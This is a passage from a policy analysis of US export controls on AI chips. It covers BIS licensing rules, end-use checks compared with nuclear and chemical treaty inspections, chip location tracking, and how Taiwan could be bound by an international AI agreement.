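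The rule treated 18 close allies much better than other countries. They included South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and nine other European Union members, but not Poland or the other 16 members. Companies from the 18 countries could receive chips in those countries under a licence exception. The buyer had to give a one-time certification, and exporters had to report some large orders once the total reached 253 million TPP, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. That total equals nearly 16,000 of the Korean chips. The sale of 2,000 would therefore have required paperwork, but probably no licence or report.

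Most other countries could each import up to 790 million TPP of chips through 2027, about 50,000 H100s, for use outside authorised data centres. Companies could apply for authorisation to build larger sites. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds of authorisation. A "universal" authorisation let a company from the United States or certain partner countries build in most of the world, while a "national" one covered specified locations. Both came with conditions on access and security. A Korean company with universal authorisation would have had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country.

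None of those limits applied to a Korean company that operated only in Korea. The AI Diffusion Rule is good evidence that BIS is willing to claim jurisdiction over chips inside allied countries. But BIS exempted the closest allies from American limits on their domestic data centres, so the rule doesn't show that an ally would accept them.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The announcement did not remove the rule's text from the regulations, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later treated the rule as still codified, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Office also decided that the instruction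 not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

*Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for Japanese exporters, reports that the worldwide wording was still in place on 1 October 2026. The Federal Register notice confirmed in July that, in practice, BIS was enforcing the licence requirement only for certain countries of concern and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the requirement for those companies dated from November 2023 and did not depend on the AI Diffusion Rule.

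The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its provision on model weights. The table shows how the treatment of AI chips sold inside South Korea changed.

| Period | US licence requirement for the Korean sale |
|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2025 | None, unless the buyer belonged to a company from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| January to May 2025 | Worldwide requirement in the text, with an exception for companies from close allies |
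| May 2025 to November 2026 | Same text, but BIS enforced only the narrower scope |
| From 19 November 2026 | No general requirement, but checks on the chip's designer and the data centre's customers |

In between, BIS considered another broad rule, called "AI Action Plan Implementation". It sent the final rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule was probably the draft licence requirement for almost all AI chip exports that the Korea Economic Institute of America described. The November rule did not revive the idea of licensing large exports to every country.

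### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The November rule deals mainly with a way around the chip controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best AI chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of the chips may have been smuggled into China, but companies had less need to smuggle chips they could rent openly.

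BIS now requires a licence to supply AI chips to any data centre that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this limit can apply to one data centre or several linked ones. The limit equals 750 of the Korean chips. If the cloud company near Seoul rented 700 to a Chinese customer, the total would be 11.2 million TPP, below the limit. Renting out 800 would bring the total to 12.8 million and require a licence.

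The requirement also covers chips already in place, so an operator that later starts providing restricted access must obtain BIS's permission even if no chips move. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If an operator refuses to provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Korean data centre might therefore have to satisfy BIS about its customers before buying more hardware.

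BIS will consider licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, and that evasion could lead to import restrictions and Entity List designations.

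The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for certain US-related buyers. The commerce secretary can add other places after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The secretary could in principle add South Korea, but BIS chose the five countries because it thought chips were being diverted from them to China, which is a different problem from a Korean company training a large model for itself.

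The rule's legal basis is open to question. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR, because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore concludes that the rule appears to claim wider authority than before. BIS answers that its 2023 ban on exporting chips "for" Chinese companies already covered chips that those companies would use remotely. That argument would not cover a Korean data centre serving only Korean customers.

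### What a new rule could add

BIS could restore a worldwide licence requirement and make the exception for allies conditional on compliance with an AI agreement. In the Korean example, the rule could require the designer to report the sale. It could also require the cloud company to state where the chips are, protect them from theft and report any resale. These conditions would allow some tracking of chips without a Korean law.

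Recent US rules on chip exports to China offer a model for such conditions. In January 2026 BIS began to consider some exports of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming denial. According to Pillsbury (2026), exporters must provide information on the buyer's physical security, its checks on customers and any remote users connected to certain countries. An American laboratory must test samples before export, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of those to US customers. These demanding terms show that a licence can regulate much more than the delivery of chips.

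The United Arab Emirates accepted a different bargain, under which its government agencies and approved companies have been able to receive AI chips without individual licences since July 2026. Two Emirati AI companies were also approved, but to keep that status they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Washington could evidently use access to chips to influence where a foreign company would be based. It would probably find it harder to demand this of Samsung, which has its own chip plants and makes memory that American companies need.

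BIS could also try to regulate AI training through an end-use rule, such as one requiring a licence for any chip that the supplier knows will be used in a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. If the cloud company later planned a run above that ceiling, BIS could treat the change of use as an in-country transfer. The November rule's treatment of installed chips is a precedent, though this case would lack the link to a Chinese customer. The legal basis would be weaker, so Congress would probably need to authorise the rule to make it secure.

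Even then, American officials would have no authority in South Korea to order the company to stop training or to shut down its computers. BIS could fine the company, put it on the Entity List or bar it from transactions involving items under the EAR. Those penalties might deter a company that expected to buy more chips. The Korean government could shut down the computers under a domestic law before the run finished.

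### Why controlling supply does not control training

A rule on supply determines whether a company gets a chip, while what the company may do with chips it already has depends on a rule on training. The difference matters because AI chips last for years, whereas a training run that an agreement might prohibit can take days or weeks.

If the 2,000 Korean chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed, a reasonable assumption for training, they would perform 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level at which a run would need inspectors' approval, in about three and a half hours, and the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> in about two weeks. Refusing to sell the company more chips the following month would come too late to stop such a run.

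The same calculation shows why the November rule could not serve as a training limit. At that speed, 750 chips would take about 39 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a Chinese company could rent just under the amount that requires a licence and exceed the proposed ceiling in under six weeks. The threshold is reasonable for BIS's purpose, which was to stop Chinese companies from renting significant volumes of computing power, but it is much too high for the MIRI draft.

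BIS came closest to regulating training itself in a May 2025 policy statement, described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The statement warned that a foreign company could be put on the Entity List for training a model on behalf of a company from China or another arms-embargoed country, if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning depended on the customer and the model's possible use, and set no limit on the size of a run, so it would not have applied to a Korean company training a civilian model for itself.

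The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was no substitute for ratification either. It could have required a licence to send a powerful model's weights abroad, but a Korean company could have trained the model and used it in Korea. An agreement meant to prevent dangerous models from existing would have to apply before their training is finished.

### Tools, parts and software for allied plants

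Since BIS has little direct control over a training run inside an allied country, it might put pressure on the chipmaker instead. A Korean foundry, for example, needs a steady supply of American tools, spare parts and software. BIS could license these on condition that the foundry sell AI chips only to operators that accept the agreement's limits.

BIS has used controls on chipmaking equipment to constrain Korean companies before, though at their plants in China. Samsung and SK Hynix used to receive American equipment there under standing authorisations. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end these after 120 days. It said it would license the equipment needed to keep existing plants running but did not intend to license expansion or upgrades. The two companies later received annual licences for 2026. The limit on expansion and upgrades comes close to a cap on output, and BIS imposed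 it without any new duty under Korean law.

Applying the same method inside South Korea would be a much larger step. BIS wrote the FDPRs for chipmaking equipment to restrict sales to China and listed Chinese plants, as described in Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. It would have to extend the rules to more destinations and end the exemptions for Dutch and Japanese suppliers so that those suppliers could not replace American tools. Samsung and SK Hynix would have strong reasons to ask Seoul for help, and any interruption to memory supplies would also hurt American customers.

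The pressure would also fall on the wrong company. If the cloud company near Seoul trained a prohibited model, the foundry might know nothing about it. The toolmaker's licence would have to bind the foundry, the foundry's contract would have to bind the designer, and the designer's contract would have to bind the cloud company. Each seller could refuse future business to a customer that broke the terms, but none could easily take back the chips. This arrangement might deter a customer that needed regular deliveries, but it would do little to stop one that had decided to complete a single large training run.

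BIS could pressure the chip's designer more quickly by restricting its access to design software. In May 2025 BIS told leading American suppliers that they needed licences to sell such software to China, then dropped the requirement in early July. A designer without current software might be unable to finish its next chip, but the cloud company could keep using the chips it already had.

Conditions on finished American chips are more promising, because they apply directly to the data centre. Most large Korean operators buy from Nvidia and will want newer models every few years. BIS could refuse to license the next delivery if an operator broke a training limit. But if it used this power often, operators would have more reason to buy Korean chips. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) found that even close allies were calling for AI computing power from outside the United States.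 A Korean chip made with American tools would still fall under US jurisdiction, but BIS would have to rely on the weaker controls over the foundry.

### How much production and computing power is involved

South Korea, Japan and Europe make only a small share of the world's leading AI processors. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC made around 90 percent in 2025, which leaves about 10 percent for Samsung, Intel, China's SMIC and everyone else. Some of that comes from China, so South Korea, Japan and Europe must together make less than 10 percent.

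South Korea has most of the relevant capacity because Samsung's plants there can make advanced processors. Japan's Rapidus plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027, while TSMC's plant in Kumamoto makes older generations. Intel makes advanced processors in Ireland, though mainly for its own products rather than for AI chip designers. Domestic production would be a larger problem for an agreement if Rapidus succeeded or Samsung won more orders from AI companies.

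SK Hynix and Samsung together held roughly four-fifths of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research, and made most of it in South Korea. A Korean processor could therefore use Korean HBM, so the most important parts of an AI chip might never leave the country.

South Korea, Japan and Europe also have a small share of computing power. The Foundation for American Innovation's estimate of the American and Chinese shares leaves about 10 percent for all other countries combined, including the Gulf states, India and Canada, so the three together must have less than that. But if the estimate counts chips by owner, the three could host a larger share than they own, because American companies run many data centres in Europe and Japan.

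A small share can still be a lot of hardware. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 processors to the Korean government and companies including Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, together they could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under three hours and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 11 days. Many will be in separate clusters, and their owners will use them for factories, research and online services as well as training. But the planned Korean supply would be enough for more than 16,000 clusters at the MIRI draft's registration threshold of 16 H100s.

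## US end-use checks compared with treaty inspections

Under an AI agreement, someone would have to visit clusters like these and the plants that supply them. The United States already sends officials to foreign companies to find out what became of goods covered by the EAR, in visits that BIS calls end-use checks. Pre-licence checks take place before BIS decides on a licence application, and post-shipment verifications after the goods arrive. The International Trade Administration's *Export Controls*, a US government guide for exporters, defines a check as an on-site verification of a "non-U.S. party", so BIS does not use them on American companies at home.

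### How BIS carries out a check

The process has five steps, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026):

1. A BIS specialist chooses a shipment, buyer or destination, using shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports, and a supervisor approves the choice.
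2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit with the US embassy.
3. The officer goes to the place where the goods ended up and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating, which the supervisor confirms or changes.
5. If the result is bad, the specialist adds the company to an internal watch list and may open an investigation.

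Suppose BIS has licensed 500 AI chips for a data centre in Malaysia. A US officer checking them would normally bring the licence and its conditions, the invoice and a product description. The officer would ask to see the chips, compare them with the paperwork and ask who uses them. If the owner had sold some, the officer would ask for documents showing where they went. The officer has no police powers in Malaysia and could not search a locked room or copy a computer log without permission.

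BIS cites the Export Control Reform Act as its authority for these visits, but the Act doesn't oblige anyone in Malaysia or China to admit American officials. The officer needs the company's cooperation and often the host government's. China agreed to procedures for the visits in 2004, according to *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004), a summary of trade talks. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's commerce ministry routinely "constrained" the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

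Specialists also choose sites largely from American export records, which makes rules on foreign-made goods harder to enforce. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia does not normally generate a US export filing. BIS would learn of it only from a licence application, a required report, a tip or intelligence.

### What follows a refusal

BIS gives each check one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is following the rules, "unfavourable" means the officer found signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check. BIS may put a company it cannot verify on the Unverified List. According to BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), a listed company can no longer receive goods under licence exceptions, and it must sign a statement before receiving goods that need no licence.

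Since October 2022, BIS has also had a timetable for cases where a government does not cooperate with checks. If 60 days pass without a completed check, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List, as HSF Kramer's *BIS Implements Sweeping New Export Controls Targeting China* (2022) explains. After another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. A company that was willing to be inspected can therefore lose its American suppliers because its government blocked the visit. BIS also lists companies for their own conduct. In September 2025 it added an Indian firm, AR Sales, to the Entity List for diverting goods to Russia and for evasive behaviour that prevented checks (BIS 2025).

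The threat seems to have worked on China, at least for a time. When BIS announced the timetable, it put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List, including the memory maker YMTC. Two months later it removed 25 Chinese organisations after completing checks on them. Post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the next year, though some of the increase must be due to China lifting its pandemic restrictions that winter. The threat could only influence companies that still wanted American goods. After YMTC went on the Entity List in December 2022, BIS had much less to threaten it with.

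### How many checks BIS makes, and what they find

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-licence checks. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88 percent of the total. BIS had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each would have made roughly 135 checks that year. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and its head, Kessler (2026), asked Congress to fund a total of 65.

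*Enforcement Efforts to Combat China's Military-Civilian Fusion Strategy* (2026), an audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, counted 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024, including 174 in 2024. American companies sent more than 9.3 million shipments there over the same five years, about 14,600 for each verification. That ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm goods, pose little risk.

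BIS's handling of the checks it did approve is harder to excuse. The auditors found 99 of the 642 still open in BIS's tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of those 99, and eight of the others had been open for two years or more. BIS managers did not know this until the auditors told them. In at least 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, specialists had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list, so their later licence applications might not have received extra scrutiny.

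The two audits give the clearest breakdown of results for Russia and Belarus. Of 676 related checks in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, officers rated 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS presents the combined total, almost 20 percent, as evidence that checks work. But specialists pick suspicious cases to check, so the figure doesn't show how many buyers break the rules. In most of the 94 unverified checks, officers couldn't find out whether the buyer had complied. The GAO's *Export Controls* reported similar trouble with access in 2004. About one check in seven was unverified, and an AI agreement could hardly tolerate being unable to account for the chips in that share of large clusters.

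### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

The most serious known breach of the chip controls was discovered without an end-use check. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US government. TSMC found that the die matched one it was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying that company. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

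TSMC knew that it was making large numbers of advanced dies for a Chinese customer, but no public evidence shows that it knew they were going to Huawei. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. It later told investors that a foundry has limited information about who uses the products containing its chips, which is generally true. However, TSMC had made an Ascend processor for Huawei before the 2020 controls, so it was arguably well placed to notice a similar design.

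Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government sources, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, put the number matching Sophgo's order at almost 3 million. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so even the lower figure would be enough for about a million processors. Huawei was reported to be making fewer than that in 2026, 750,000, though of a model that differs in performance.

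An officer who visited Sophgo might have asked where the dies were, but BIS would first have needed a reason to send one. BIS has depended on someone else's disclosure in other cases too. According to Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, the German company Bosch admitted selling Huawei about $72.4 million of sensors and software without licences between 2020 and 2024, and agreed to pay BIS a penalty of about $36 million. The sales continued for four years even though they violated one of BIS's best-known rules.

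### What BIS asked of foundries in January 2025

BIS first reacted by telling TSMC in a letter to stop sending certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers from 11 November 2024. In January 2025, it added Sophgo to the Entity List and issued the due-diligence rule for foundries and packaging companies.

Before the rule, a foundry mostly had to judge a chip's performance from what the designer told it. Since 2023, BIS had asked foundries to treat a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. BIS later saw that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit, and that a customer could order dies just below the warning level and have another company package them into something more powerful. A foundry might not be able to check, because its contract could forbid it to analyse the customer's design files.

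The rule relies on facts that a foundry or packaging company can measure. It presumes that a chip made with a sufficiently advanced process is a controlled AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets the criteria for authorised status. If neither applies, the foundry or an approved packaging company must confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries must also vet newer customers and report sales to them.

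This would have made the Sophgo order much harder to place. As a Chinese company, Sophgo would not have qualified as an authorised designer, and TSMC could not have relied on its description of the chip. But a designer that hid its Chinese owners might still qualify, and after delivery the foundry would know no more about the chips than TSMC did.

### Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections

Two treaty systems suggest what inspectors could do under an AI agreement. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Many of these states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine inspections of declared sites and challenge inspections,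 which a party can demand if it suspects another of cheating.

| | BIS end-use check | IAEA safeguards | Chemical weapons challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | US law authorises the visit, but the company and often its government must consent | Binding agreement between the state and the IAEA | Binding duty under the Convention, with no right to refuse |
| Notice | By arrangement with the company or its government | A week or 24 hours for most routine inspections, and none for some; 24 hours or 2 hours for extra access under the Additional Protocol | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country |
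| Scope | Goods under the EAR, their use and related documents | Nuclear material and declared facilities; under the Additional Protocol, other buildings on nuclear sites and some places elsewhere | Any location, declared or not, with measures to protect secrets |
| Who may request a visit | BIS | The IAEA | Any party |
| Consequence of refusal | Unverified List, then possibly the Entity List | The IAEA's board can report the state to the UN Security Council | The parties can restrict the state's treaty rights and refer the case to the UN |

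In recent years the IAEA has made roughly 3,000 verification visits annually to about 1,300 facilities and other locations, which is not vastly more visits than BIS makes. Its advantage is that it returns to the same places, with a state's declarations, earlier measurements and often its own cameras and seals to compare against, whereas BIS usually starts from a single shipment.

Treaty rights don't guarantee access either. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and announced the next month that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but the inspectors did not get into the sites, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The demand did give other governments an early and public warning. BIS can give a similar warning about a company, but a government that turns away a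 BIS officer usually hasn't violated any commitment.

No party requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing. The 1998 US act that implements the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A host country can also take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site. That delay might be acceptable for a chemical plant, where traces remain, but an AI company could stop a training run and delete the records in an afternoon. An AI agreement would need faster access, or recording equipment already in place.

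### Inspecting a chip plant

To verify an AI agreement, inspectors would have to know how many chips existed before they could tell whether any were missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few plants make the chips, whereas secret data centres may be hard to find, and several small ones can train a model together. Inspectors would first locate the chips, either by monitoring the plants or by checking owners' declarations. They would then use cameras, repeated counts or devices on the chips to check whether any had moved.

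Monitors at a chip plant could account for dies much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Suppose a plant processes 1,000 wafers with 60 large dies on each, and tests show that 70 percent of the 60,000 dies work. The packaging company should receive 42,000 good dies, and the plant should destroy the other 18,000. If the plant reported that only 65 percent worked, it could send out 3,000 good dies as scrap. That would be enough for more than 180 clusters at the MIRI draft's registration threshold if each die became a processor like the H100. Monitors would therefore need the test results as well as the delivery notes, and would have to watch the plant destroy its rejects.

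Chain-of-custody records would keep track of the dies after they left the plant. Each processor would have an identity number, and the seller and buyer would both confirm every transfer. Inspectors could pick a sample of numbers and ask the last recorded owner of each to produce the chip. Under this system, Sophgo would have had to account for its dies, or for the products containing them, long before anyone opened a Huawei processor.

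Resale makes end use difficult to verify. In March 2026, according to BIS, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are right, checking the first buyer's paperwork would have revealed little about where the servers ended up. Inspectors would have to count the hardware itself, and count it again later.

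### What US officials could obtain through licences

Washington could get some of these measures by making them conditions of supply. BIS already does this under its validated end-user programme, which lets approved foreign companies receive goods without individual licences. Applicants must consent in writing to periodic on-site reviews by the US government, according to BIS's *Validated End User Program FAQs*. BIS could require the same consent from any data centre that wanted new AI chips. It could also require the operator to keep a register of serial numbers and let officers install cameras.

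BIS has similar leverage over chip plants, because they need American tools and parts. It could require TSMC or SK Hynix to report wafer starts, yields and deliveries as a condition of a licence. The companies would probably resist giving details of their customers. In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers for data on stocks, orders and customers. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix responded but withheld confidential information about individual customers. That request was voluntary, so BIS might get more by making disclosure a licence condition. However, the South Korean government also restricts the transfer of sensitive chip technology and could object to some disclosures.

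Stationing permanent monitors inside a plant would be even harder. A company can agree to admit them, but American officials could not live and work in South Korea or the Netherlands for long without the government's approval. A government willing to approve foreign inspectors might prefer to give the task to an international body in which it had a vote.

Licence conditions also cover only the sites BIS has been told about. A company hiding a cluster would not apply for a licence at that address, and BIS has no equivalent of a challenge inspection that would let it send officers there. It could use intelligence to cut off the suspected owner from US exports, which might be a severe penalty, but it would still not know what was in the building.

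If China were a party to the agreement, it might see only the results of these checks that Washington chose to share, because American law restricts the release of licensing information unless the commerce secretary decides that release is in the national interest. China also could not use the checks to learn about American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI computing power. An agreement could fix this by sending joint teams, but host countries would then have to consent to non-American inspectors.

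### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would give the US a way to check on exported chips without visiting them. Eastland reported that it would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared the act for inclusion in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, but Congress had not yet passed that bill.

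The chip industry has moved from objecting to partly complying. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the processors' locations for US government audits. This shows that some form of tracking is practical when customers cooperate, but it is weaker evidence that tracking would work on a customer trying to deceive Nvidia.

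Scher and Thiergart describe a method that relies less on the owner's honesty. Servers in known places send a message to the chip, which answers with a code made from a secret key stored inside it. The servers time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2

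If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is within 400 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China. A slow connection can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The test is harder to use in South Korea because Seoul is less than 400 kilometres from the nearest Chinese coast, so a server there would need a reply within about 3 milliseconds to rule out China with any margin.

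The weak point is the secret key. If someone extracted it, a computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before a government could rely on this method, especially if the cheater was another state. Until then, inspectors could use it to decide which sites to visit, since a chip that stopped responding would at least be a reason to investigate.

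The Act would probably help BIS with smuggling. Officers could not visit every buyer in Malaysia, but they could investigate those whose chips had stopped responding or been moved. As Eastland describes the bill, it concerns chips sent abroad, so it would not obviously cover a Korean chip that a Korean company used at home, and it would not create a right to enter any building.

### Location and computation

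Even a perfect location check would not show whether a data centre was following the agreement's limits on training. The 2,000 Korean chips in the data centre near Seoul could spend two weeks answering customers' questions with an existing model, or training a new one past the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. In either case, every chip would report from the right address, and an officer who came to count them would find all 2,000.

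Scher and Thiergart treat checking what chips are used for as a separate problem and are less optimistic about it. One approach is for the data centre to log what its chips did and let inspectors rerun parts of the work to see if the results match. The inspectors would need a computer that both sides trusted not to leak the company's secrets, and no such computer exists yet. Measuring electricity use would be less intrusive, but it probably could not distinguish training from other work if the operator tried to disguise it.

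Limiting the connections between groups of chips appears more promising. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions in text sends out very little. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, for example, 128 chips and only a slow link to everything outside it. The group could then serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. This would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code.

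BIS could make such a limit a condition of a chip licence, but someone would have to inspect the cables and return often enough to confirm that nobody had changed them. A single officer making 135 visits a year to buyers of every kind of controlled product could not do that for even one country's data centres.

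## Taiwan, which makes the leading chips and cannot join most treaties

Taiwan probably could not ratify an AI agreement, even if its government and legislature wanted to, because most countries do not recognise it as a state. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could ratify one if their parliaments approved, and US export rules would be needed in place of ratification until they did. For Taiwan, the rules might have to replace ratification permanently unless negotiators found another way to bind it.

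### Where TSMC makes its chips

TSMC makes over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to Allen and Goldston, and Scher and colleagues give a similar figure for its share of AI processors. Its share of all contract chipmaking revenue was lower, at about 70 percent in 2025 according to TrendForce, because many other foundries make older chips. Taiwan also has a large packaging company, ASE, and a chip designer, MediaTek.

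Most of TSMC's advanced production is in Taiwan. Its first plant in Arizona began making 4-nanometre chips in volume in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia presented the first wafer of its Blackwell AI processors made there. TSMC does not publish the share of AI chips it makes abroad. It said in April 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. Only one Arizona plant was in volume production at the end of 2025, so the share was probably well below 30 percent then.

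A plant in Arizona is under US jurisdiction, so Congress could require it to admit inspectors without any agreement with Taiwan. The US government has been pushing TSMC to build more plants there. In January 2026 the United States agreed to lower its tariff on most Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent, and Taiwanese companies committed to invest at least $250 billion in the United States. But Taiwanese officials have said that the newest processes must stay in Taiwan, and TSMC's own plans would leave about 70 percent of its most advanced capacity outside Arizona.

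### Why Taiwan cannot simply sign

In October 1971 the UN General Assembly recognised the People's Republic of China as the only lawful representative of China and expelled the delegates of the Republic of China, which is still the official name of Taiwan's government. Most global treaties are open only to states, and the UN Secretary-General, who receives the ratifications for many of them, does not accept Taiwan's.

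The IAEA's statute poses the same difficulty. It lets countries outside the UN join but refers to members as "states", as Defense One's *Add Taiwan to the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020) points out. The agency's 35-member board would also have to recommend Taiwan's admission.

Taiwan has obligations under some older treaties. It ratified the NPT in 1970 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the United States regards it as bound by both, according to the White House's *Text of a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2014). But when China joined the NPT in 1992, it declared Taiwan's ratification illegal and void.

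China's consent would matter much less if China stayed outside an AI agreement. The countries in Belfield's proposed coalition could write a text for Taiwan to sign under some agreed name, though they do not recognise Taiwan as a state either and might worry about Chinese retaliation. If China were a party, it would help negotiate the text and could refuse any wording that treated Taiwan as a state. Under the MIRI draft, it would also sit on the Executive Council, so it could object to Taiwan's participation after the agreement took effect.

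### Trade, fishing and unofficial offices

Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". The organisation's rules allow a territory to join if it runs its own trade policy, whether or not it is a state. Taiwan has a vote and can bring disputes, including against China. But China had joined three weeks earlier, and other members had accepted that Taiwan would not enter first.

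Fisheries agreements let Taiwan take part as a "fishing entity". In the body that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific, a fishing entity accepts the rules in a written instrument, separate from the ratifications that states deposit. Taiwan takes part in the body's decisions as "Chinese Taipei", alongside China. Governments accepted this because Taiwan has one of the world's largest distant-water fleets, and catch limits would mean little without it. The same reasoning applies to TSMC, so an AI agreement could create a category for "chip-producing economies". Unlike the nuclear arrangement described below, this would give Taiwan a say in the rules.

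Taiwan and the United States deal with each other through unofficial offices, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) for Washington and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) for Taipei. AIT's *AIT-TECRO Energy Agreements* lists several of their agreements, including a 2011 arrangement on nuclear regulation and safety, and the two offices also signed the January 2026 trade deal. These agreements can create detailed duties, but only the United States can hold Taiwan to them, so on their own they would give China no assurance.

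Taiwan can also copy international rules without joining the bodies that write them. It is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it bases its main export control list on the EU's, which incorporates Wassenaar's. Taiwan needs no one else's consent to do this, but it can also change the list whenever it likes.

### How nuclear inspections survived the loss of a UN seat

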